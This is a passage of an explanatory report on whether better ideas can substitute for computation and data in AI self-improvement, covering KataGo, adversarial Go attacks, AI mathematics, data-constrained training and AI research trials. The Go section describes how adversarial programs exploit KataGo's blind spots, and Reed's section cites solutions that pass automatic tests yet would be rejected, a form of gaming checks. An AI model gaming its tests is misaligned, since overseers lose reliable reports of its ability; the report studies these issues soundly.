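DeepMind soon generalised the method into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, equivalent to running one chip for about 41 years (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, took the equivalent of about 74 years on one graphics chip (GPU). David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo, which overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. This came to 1.4 GPU-years,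 about a fiftieth of the computation ELF used.

To see where the saving came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Training time without it | Particular to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times | partly |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60 times | no |
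| Telling the network about some Go concepts and skipping needless final moves | 1.55 times | yes |
| Searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves | 1.37 times | no |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | no |
| Trying unlikely moves more often, but leaving the failures out of the training data | 1.25 times | no |

The first improvement helps because the result of a game gives very little information about where the loser went wrong. If the network also has to predict who will own each of the 361 points, its errors show which part of the board it misjudged. The fourth improvement reduces computation directly. For most of the run, KataGo explored an average of 400 continuations per move, compared with ELF's 1,600.

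The product of the six factors is about 9, well short of 50. Differences in engineering probably explain some of the gap. Wu also suspected that his tests, which lasted about two days each, understated the gains, because several improvements did little at first and helped more as training went on. An AI researcher that relied on even shorter tests might have rejected these improvements.

KataGo is good evidence that better ideas can replace a great deal of computing power. Wu needed no new facts about the world and had a tiny fraction of DeepMind's hardware. But he still had to train networks to find out which ideas worked and how much computation they saved, which was practical because a strong Go network is small. Researchers also can't assume that a saving in one game will carry over to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) started from KataGo's methods and found that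 their usefulness depends on the game. Playing more games to the end may be the best use of computation in Go, where games are long, while chess may benefit more from searching extra positions.

The improvements have continued. Since November 2020, volunteers have generated more than 106 million training games for KataGo. In August 2026, the project began moving its self-play to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks.

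Researchers have also used a mathematical proof to greatly reduce the computation needed to solve Go on small boards. No one knows perfect play on a full-size board, and computers have solved empty boards only up to about 30 points. One difficulty is the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates any earlier position. The same position can be a win after one sequence of moves and a loss after another, so a solver can't always reuse its result for a position it has already solved. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved that such results can often be reused. Roughly speaking, a proof that a player wins stays valid under a different history unless the winner would have to create a position that has already occurred. Reusing proofs this way cut the search about 6,000-fold compared with reusing them only when the earlier positions were identical. Their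 program solves the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, while the previous best took five and a quarter hours with a similar setup.

This is close to what Schmidhuber wanted from his Gödel machine, a program change that comes with a proof of its soundness. The researchers could prove their change was sound because the rules and the definition of a correct answer are both exact. Wu had no comparable theorem to prove about which network would learn fastest.

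### How weak players beat the strongest programs

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a match against KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone handicap and had spent months studying the program, but said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. Yet some players who would lose to an ordinary amateur can beat KataGo without a handicap.

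In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo explored ten million positions per move.

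The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Its developer has suggested that the network uses a local method to check whether stones are safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Human amateurs see the danger easily and beat the attacker. Experts have also learned to use the trick without a computer's help against several leading Go programs.

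KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the repaired program. One won 65% of its games with a variant of the ring. The developer added positions from that attack too. An attacker using another variant then won 56% of its games against the next version, even when KataGo explored 65,536 positions per move.

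They also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back, but the superko rule forbids the capture. This attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo at a lower search setting that was still superhuman. KataGo missed this consequence of the rule even though its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids.

Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of its games. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched more deeply, so the repair had some benefit. In the second, they built a strong Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's older type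 of network, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these errors. A program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters positions that its own style of play avoids, so it can go on misjudging them for millions of games. But the missing knowledge follows from the rules of Go, and other programs found it by using more computation to play against KataGo in a different way.

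KataGo has kept getting stronger in ordinary games despite this weakness. By analogy, blind spots need not slow down a self-improving AI, but they could make it unreliable in ways its usual tests don't reveal. If an AI lab checks each new system mainly with tests written by the previous one, both may have the same blind spot.

### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

In mathematics, a proof checker can judge a program's work, as counting the board does in Go. Suppose a program has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, adds them and rewrites the sum as 2(*a* + *b*). The checker confirms that each line follows from the definitions and earlier results, which doesn't require knowing how to find a proof. If the program writes 2*ab* in the last line instead, the checker rejects that line.

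DeepMind's AlphaProof used such a checker as its verifier. *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* (Varoquaux, 2025) outlines the method. A language model first learns from many existing proofs how to continue a partial one. It then trains by attempting problems and having the checker mark its solutions, much as companies now train language models on mathematics and programming. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate DeepMind program solved a fourth, together enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours for all six problems.

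Human proofs were useful here because a random string of symbols is almost never a proof of anything interesting, so a program starting from nothing would have almost no successes to learn from. Training can start from nothing in Go because even a game between two programs playing at random ends with a winner. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas a program may fail at a hard theorem a thousand times, and the checker's rejections do not show which attempt came closest. AlphaProof got around this during the contest by generating variations of a hard problem and training on them until it could solve the original.

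The checker turned out to be unnecessary for competition problems. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, and that three former Olympiad winners graded them. But expert grading is slow and becomes a bottleneck when a model produces hundreds of research papers.

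### The results of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's strongest paid service, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times). If the failures took as long as the successes, that comes to about 32 hours of such thinking per result, which is very little for a problem that specialists had left open for years.

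Some problems needed much more computation. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. By contrast, nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

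One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which for numbers *s* above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and study its zeros, the points where it equals 0. A smooth formula gives roughly how many primes lie below a number *x*, and a zero with real part β contributes an error of about $x^{\beta}$ to that estimate, so the zeros with the largest real part contribute the largest errors. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8.

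There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Leaving aside factors that grow more slowly, the new bound limits the formula's error to about 10⁷⁰, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰. Earlier bounds could not rule out an error of $x^{0.999}$ for very large *x*. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found them all at 1/2, but there are infinitely many, so proving even the weaker statement took an argument that covers all the zeros at once. The proof was one of the few results that did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

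The release also shows the value of a checker. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. By then about 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, but it can't check whether a theorem is new or important, or whether the formal statement means what the author intended.

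These results, like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month, support the view that AI can make major discoveries without new observations. But the model had learned from human writing and worked on problems that people had posed, so the results don't show that AI can make such discoveries without human knowledge. This reliance on human knowledge matters less for AI research, where much of the knowledge is already recorded and a lab can reuse it for every new model.

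### What carries over to AI research

This progress in Go and formal mathematics was possible because the goal stays the same and a program can check a result exactly with little computation. Some parts of AI research meet these conditions much more fully than others.

| Work | Fixed goal? | How to check the result | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | yes | count the board | almost none |
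| Proving a stated theorem | yes | run a proof checker | usually little |
| Making existing code faster | yes | time it and compare the outputs | usually little |
| Training a small model to a set score | yes | train it and test it | hours on a few chips |
| Choosing a design for a large model | partly | train it, or extrapolate from smaller models | up to millions of dollars' worth |
| Deciding what a model should be good at | no | human judgement and experience of use | no clear amount |

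Making code faster is the task most like Go, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has already sped up some code by trial and error. Even here, checking the result is less exact than scoring a Go board, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

Training a small model to a set score is closer to Wu's work on KataGo. Willison (2026) quotes figures from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. OpenAI's GPT-2 took a week and about $43,000 to train in 2019. By January 2026, a model trained with nanochat could beat GPT-2's score after about three hours and $73 of training. Some of this almost 600-fold reduction in cost came from better chips. At $73 a run, a researcher can try a thousand ideas for $73,000, less than twice the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019.

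Running the same thousand trials on models as large as the leading ones would cost more than any company could pay, so labs rely on small runs, which can rank designs in the wrong order. Wu had a mild form of this problem with a network that took 19 days to train.

The goal also changes as a language model improves. Once the model reaches the top of a test, the test can no longer guide research, whereas a Go program never runs out of harder opponents because they improve along with it. OpenAI gave its model open mathematical problems partly because the model had outgrown the company's existing benchmarks. Someone then has to choose what to measure next, and a poor choice may not become apparent until people use the resulting model.

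Go can also be used to test automated AI research on a small scale. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*), Eric Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google, explains how he used AI coding agents to rebuild a strong Go program for a few thousand dollars in rented computing. *AutoGo* reports that his best network wins 77% of its games against a KataGo network from April 2026, but doesn't give the match conditions. The agents wrote code, ran experiments and tuned settings well. They struggled to choose the next question and to abandon approaches that weren't working, even though every network they trained could be scored by playing Go.

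## Experiments on how far computation can replace data

A Go program can generate as many training games as its chips allow, but a language model starts from text that people have written. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, say that each year web text grows by about 3%, while the computation used to train models to predict text grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls data the true limit in the long run, because a lab can always get more computation by adding chips or training for longer.

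Researchers test how much a shortage of text would matter by training a model on a small, fixed amount of text with a great deal of computation. They then measure the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Saving a factor of five in data means that an ordinary method would need five times as much text to reach the same loss.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to use extra computation is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. One of them was trained on 44 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

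They fitted a formula to their results. If a text has $U$ tokens and the model reads it $R$ more times after the first pass, the training is worth about

$$D' = U + 15\,U\left(1-e^{-R/15}\right)$$

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and sixty are worth 15.7. No number of passes is ever worth more than sixteen.

Repetition can do harm in practice, which this formula does not allow for. Kim and colleagues found that after enough passes over the same text, loss on unseen text starts to rise because the model is memorising what it reads. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured where this happens for one fixed training method. With half a billion tokens, they predict that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million adjustable numbers trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point extra computation makes the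 result worse, whether it goes into a bigger model or more passes. Bigger models also tolerate less repetition. With the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million adjustable numbers to 4 for one with two billion.

### Training many models on one text

Better training methods can move this limit. Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, and their best loss with standard methods was 3.75. They then strengthened weight decay, which discourages memorising by constantly pulling a model's adjustable numbers towards zero. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as the models got bigger, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

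Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. The researchers estimated that infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, a 5.17-fold saving in data. This is an extrapolation, but averaging five models they had trained cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They also estimated roughly fivefold savings on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so these experiments don't show whether the saving would hold at that scale.

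Running many models to get one answer takes a lot of computation, but a single model can learn from the group. One student model kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model group. Even a student that learned from the original text and one teacher of its own size did better than the teacher. The student was given no new facts, so the teacher had evidently not learned everything it could from the text.

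In 2026 a contest called Slowrun took this further. Entrants train on 100 million tokens and try to get the lowest loss, with plenty of computation available. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) draws on Solomonoff's method, which averages over many explanations of the data instead of choosing one. The program raises and lowers the size of its training steps in cycles and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Most copies learn partly from the predictions of the previous copy. The program then weights the copies by how much they help predict a separate sample of text.

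| Total passes over the text | Method | Loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one model | 3.802 | not given |
| 4 | one model | 3.365 | not given |
| 256 | eight separate models, averaged | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| 256 | q0 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
| 960 | q0 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

Going from one pass to four cut the loss by 0.44, while going from 256 to 960, almost another fourfold increase, cut it by only 0.016. At 256 passes, changing the method reduced the loss nearly three times as much as that last increase in computation did. This supports the comparison with Go, since a better idea helped more than extra computation, although the researchers still needed many training runs to develop it. The savings are relative to Slowrun's own starting point, so they can't be compared directly with the factor of five in the earlier experiments.

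Another contest, BabyLM, limits training text to amounts meant to be plausible for a growing child. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the main limits at 100 million and 10 million words. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may go through the text at most ten times but can use as much computation as they like.

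*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry that learns how to split words into pieces. Trained on 100 million words, its best model scored 78% on a test of grammar, compared with 75% for the organisers' baseline. It scored 55% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would give 50%. Every sentence in a text contains some grammar, but the text may mention a particular fact only once or not at all. More computation can help a model find patterns in the text it was trained on, but it can't supply a fact that the text neither states nor implies.

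### Text that models write

A lab can also have a model write more training text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in the style of an encyclopedia. They then trained a smaller model on the originals and the rewrites together. Adding rewrites improved the smaller model until the gain levelled off at about 32 per document, where it performed as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much web text without rewrites.

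The way the text was arranged also affected the saving. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the saving to 1.64 times. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off.

These savings count only the web text and leave out what Llama had learned from some 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much. The smaller model may therefore have been getting knowledge from outside that text. The researchers think most of the gain would remain if the writer had learned from the same text as the student, partly because more capable students gained more, but they could not afford to test this. The distinction matters less for a lab that already owns a good model, because it can use that model to teach the next one. However, this does not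 explain where knowledge that neither model has would come from.

### Tasks that models set themselves

In programming, a model can set problems as well as solve them, because a computer can run the code and check the answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to do both. The only example they gave it was a program that returns its input.

The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. This makes three kinds of problem, depending on which part is missing:

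- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

Python checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same output when run twice. Python also checks the model's answer.

To keep the problems at a useful level of difficulty, the researchers had the model attempt each new problem several times. The model earned no reward for setting a problem it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was one minus its success rate, so a problem it solved one time in four earned 0.75.

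The training improved programming and carried over to mathematics. A model with seven billion parameters, already specialised in code, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics tests, and from 56.6% to 61.6% across three programming tests. Its combined score was slightly higher than those of similar models trained on thousands of problems chosen by people, although the best of those models scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8%.

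The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code, and the gains depended on that earlier training. On programming and mathematics combined, a code model with 14 billion parameters gained about 13 percentage points and one with three billion gained about 6, while a version of Llama with eight billion gained only 3. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but no language model has achieved a comparable result without first training on text.

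### New abilities or greater reliability

Training a model on attempts that a verifier has graded, as in *Absolute Zero*, is a form of reinforcement learning. It might teach the model new ways to reason, or only make it more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of.

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways of reasoning, or only makes it use existing ones more often, by giving the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many tries at each problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the trained models solved more problems on one try, but the base models solved more when both had many tries. The base models already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new lines of reasoning.

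*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong both before and right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of the early improvement came from learning to write answers in the required format. But when the researchers continued one run for 2,000 more steps, accuracy that did not depend on format rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

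Whether training has given a model a new ability depends on how many tries the base model gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of tries. That is too strict to be much use for written answers, because a language model usually gives every possible text a tiny probability. With unlimited tries it would eventually write any proof, as would a program that types random letters. If training raises the model's success rate from one in a billion tries to one in two, it has supplied a way to solve the problem with little computation, which is what a lab with limited computing needs.

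Still, this kind of training can't reward a success that never happens. If a lab can run only a thousand tries per problem, its model will learn little from problems it solves once in a billion tries. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews both sides and concludes that the result depends on the base model's starting point. Training mostly improves reliability on problems the model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond those. Repeating the process on gradually harder problems might then improve a model a great deal, provided there are always problems at the right level and a verifier to check the answers.

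### The case that data shortages would only slow the loop

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) applies this to self-improving AI. It distinguishes three things a lab might lack: more data like what it already has (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), and data on skills and knowledge that its existing data doesn't cover at all (coverage).

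Forethought expects the quantity of data to cause the least trouble. Algorithmic progress reduces the need for data as well as for computation, so it does not require a growing supply of text, and researchers can use the same text in every experiment. Forethought concedes that some improvements work better with more training compute, a limit it counts as a shortage of computers. If progress would be half as fast with training compute held fixed, the returns to research, *r*, would also be half as large, which could prevent acceleration.

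Data quality is a bigger problem. Labs have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods can raise the quality of data only to about the level of the best people's work, which the article calls the human-quality ceiling. To get past it, an AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by setting hard problems whose answers it can check. Both take computation, which a lab with a fixed stock of chips also needs for other work.

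New techniques create the coverage problem. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it. The next model may then be worse at research with the new technique than with the old one until it has generated and studied many examples. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". It would shrink as AI gained sample efficiency, the ability to learn a skill from little data.

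The article argues that these problems would slow every step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays the same. If each improvement instead multiplies the handicap by another 1.5, the three steps take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress slows. In Jones's growth equation, a constant handicap lowers δ, the overall pace, while a growing one raises β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Forethought gives reasons to expect a handicap but less reason to think it would be constant. Making a better example might be much harder for a model far above human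 level than for one just above it, but the stronger model might also be much better at the task.

Another problem with extrapolating from past progress is that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for a large share of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress, as Forethought accepts. If much of that data came from human experts, part of the trend depends on a supply that an AI would exhaust. But data in some fields is already close to the best that humans can produce, and Forethought notes that if progress there has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

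### Experience that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks the missing data matters much more. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that most skills take practice, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. Programmers leave their actual work online as code, but negotiators and company directors mostly leave descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency would not help if the relevant data does not exist.

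This argument is mainly about what a self-improving AI could do outside AI research. Reed also applies it to the research itself in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters all take experience, and much of what researchers know about them is not written down. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training exercises for AI labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already holds back this work. One of his projects needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire.

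Forethought agrees that missing data could cause significant delays even before AI can do all the research, because there are few records of good research judgement. But it points out that a lab has complete access to its own research. When an AI designs a bad experiment, the lab can see what went wrong and train the next model on that mistake.

This is a good answer for work that a lab does thousands of times a day, such as writing code and running small experiments. It is weaker for decisions about the biggest training runs. A lab does only a few of these runs a year, and each takes months and a large share of its chips, so even a perfect record would contain few examples. But an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might not need more, since human researchers don't have more examples either.

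### Drift and simulation

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He expects a lab that improves its AI against its own tests to get ever higher scores while the AI's real ability falls behind. As evidence, he cites SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems with automatic marking. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass.

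Some tests are harder to game. A Slowrun entry can get a low loss on unseen text only by predicting it well. But low loss is not the final aim, and a lab also has to decide which text or tasks to measure. A closed loop could greatly improve sample efficiency and still produce a system that people find unreliable. To discover this, the lab would have to let people use the system, and then correct its tests.

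Practice in simulation avoids this delay, but it may not replace experience in the real world. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* uses driverless cars as an example. By 2021, the software in Waymo's driverless cars had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, but the cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. A programmer can simulate an officer's body fairly well, but predicting what the officer will do would require simulating something like the officer's mind.

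The same article reports that the cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. So imperfect simulation, combined with a lot of real driving, can be enough to beat people on an important measure. But the cars still sometimes had trouble with complex and unusual traffic, even though the simulated driving alone came to about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. The article predates Waymo's freeway rides, so the cars may handle such situations better now.

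Understanding AI makes a similar point about rockets. Engineers can simulate the faults they know about, but a new rocket may fail because of a fault they have not thought of, which the simulation will therefore leave out. Reed adds that some facts, such as how customers will respond to a product they have never seen, do not exist until people act.

AI research mostly avoids this difficulty because a lab can run real training on a small model instead of simulating it. The nearest equivalent to a bad simulation is a small run whose results do not hold for a large one, and correcting that takes more computation rather than more facts about the world.

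### Models and learning algorithms

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a trained model with the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought therefore argues that an AI working entirely inside a data centre only needs to find an algorithm that learns new jobs quickly. It can then learn each job from a modest amount of real experience, so it doesn't have to become good at every job while still in the data centre.

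Forethought suggests developing a learning algorithm on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or a complicated video game. An algorithm that does well on those will probably do well elsewhere too. Reed doubts that a lab could choose well between algorithms without trying them on a varied set of real problems.

The examples favour Forethought, but people remember the transformer because it transferred and have forgotten many designs that worked for only one purpose. And the games AlphaZero transferred between were games whose rules settle every result. Transferring an algorithm to work where results are slow or disputed is a bigger step, though humans can do physics and law even though evolution never selected for either.

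Human learning also suggests there may be much room for improvement. Transformer puts the practice a teenager needs to learn to drive at about 20 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because the teenager has also spent years seeing roads and handling objects. The gap in language is also huge. BabyLM's upper limit of 100 million words is less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 read. The savings of roughly four to thirteen times in the fixed-text experiments cover only a small part of that gap, and one of the best methods was already levelling off. To match people, AI researchers would probably need a new kind of learning algorithm rather than more passes over the data.

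With such an algorithm, collecting the data might not take long. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought thinks AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. But companies might refuse to share their recordings, and the AI would be watching the work rather than practising it.

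### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a test of how much an AI can discover from a fixed stock of knowledge. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, the idea is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

The facts needed to develop general relativity were available by 1911. Physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. An AI that passed this test would show that it could find a deep new theory in existing observations, but not that it could do without new observations in a field like medicine.

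A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a system might fail because it had learned too little to reason well, rather than because it lacked originality. Success could be misleading if later knowledge leaked in, for instance through a modern preface to an old book or a question that hinted at the answer. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on text from before set dates, the earliest being 1913. These models have only four billion parameters each, so they could fail for many reasons besides a lack of originality.

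In a version of the test closer to AI research, the training data would end at the start of 2017, a few months before researchers at Google published the transformer, and the testers would ask the system for a better way to build language models. The system could try its ideas on real chips, and the testers could count how many experiments it needed.

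## Trials and company records of AI doing AI research

A lab can test how good an AI is at research without hiding ten years of research from it. The lab can give the AI a current problem, let it run experiments, and record how much time, money and chips it uses. If the AI fails with plenty of all three left, more of them would probably not have helped. Companies also keep records of how their own research changes as AI takes over parts of it, but they publish only some of these records.

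### Research with an automatic score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves programs that a computer can score. Models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to a program, the computer runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of these programs multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This work took AlphaEvolve days and would have taken engineers months. According to DeepMind's paper, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its language models, while an earlier system needed millions.

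These figures imply that the program took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Better ideas produced the gain, but they applied to a small part of the computation. A 1% saving on a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money but hardly changes how soon the next model arrives.

Anthropic similarly asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Skilled people make it about 4 times as fast, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2% of the attainable speed. Engineers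 have worked on Google's main training code for years, so it has much less room for improvement. That may partly explain why AlphaEvolve, which was also an earlier system, gained so little there.

In a contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants use eight chips to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. People had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three by early 2025. A three-minute run uses 24 minutes of chip time, which costs about a dollar to rent.

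In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and the creator of nanochat, left an AI agent to do this kind of work alone for two days. The agent changed the training code of a small model, trained the model and kept the change if the loss fell. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. All of these also helped a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time nanochat takes to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

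The agent ran about 35 experiments for each success, which looks more like chemistry than mathematics. It could run that many because each experiment was small. On a leading model, computation would have been the limit. Doubling the number of layers is also a weak test of whether small runs predict large ones, since the biggest models are thousands of times larger.

METR tests models on a wider range of research tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. On its new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models complete half of the ones that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length, called the time horizon, has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.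 METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

Progress may still be faster where scoring is easy. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, all focused on programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests how well a model can write machine-learning programs for unusual problems without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that test and could have missed a change. If progress really is faster where scoring is easy, then it is limited by the supply of tasks that a verifier can score.

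### Open-ended research

Most research does not come with a score. In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, AI agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published, so the agents could not recall the answers from their training text. They had six days and $3,000 of credits. The agents wrote a paper on each question, leaving much of the time and money unused, and the human researchers rejected both papers.

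The agents stopped before they ran out of computation or outside data. They could have repeated an experiment, tested another explanation or started again with a different approach. A human researcher with days to spare would usually notice that the paper was weak. The trial therefore suggests that the agents were limited by judgement, and perhaps by a lack of ideas about what to try next.

An unspent budget does not rule out a shortage of computing. If the experiment that would have settled a question cost $30,000, an agent might sensibly have left its $3,000 unspent. Two papers are also a small sample, and the original authors may have judged harshly an approach that differed from their own. Stopping early could also come from training, which often rewards a model for finishing a task, and a company might correct that fairly easily.

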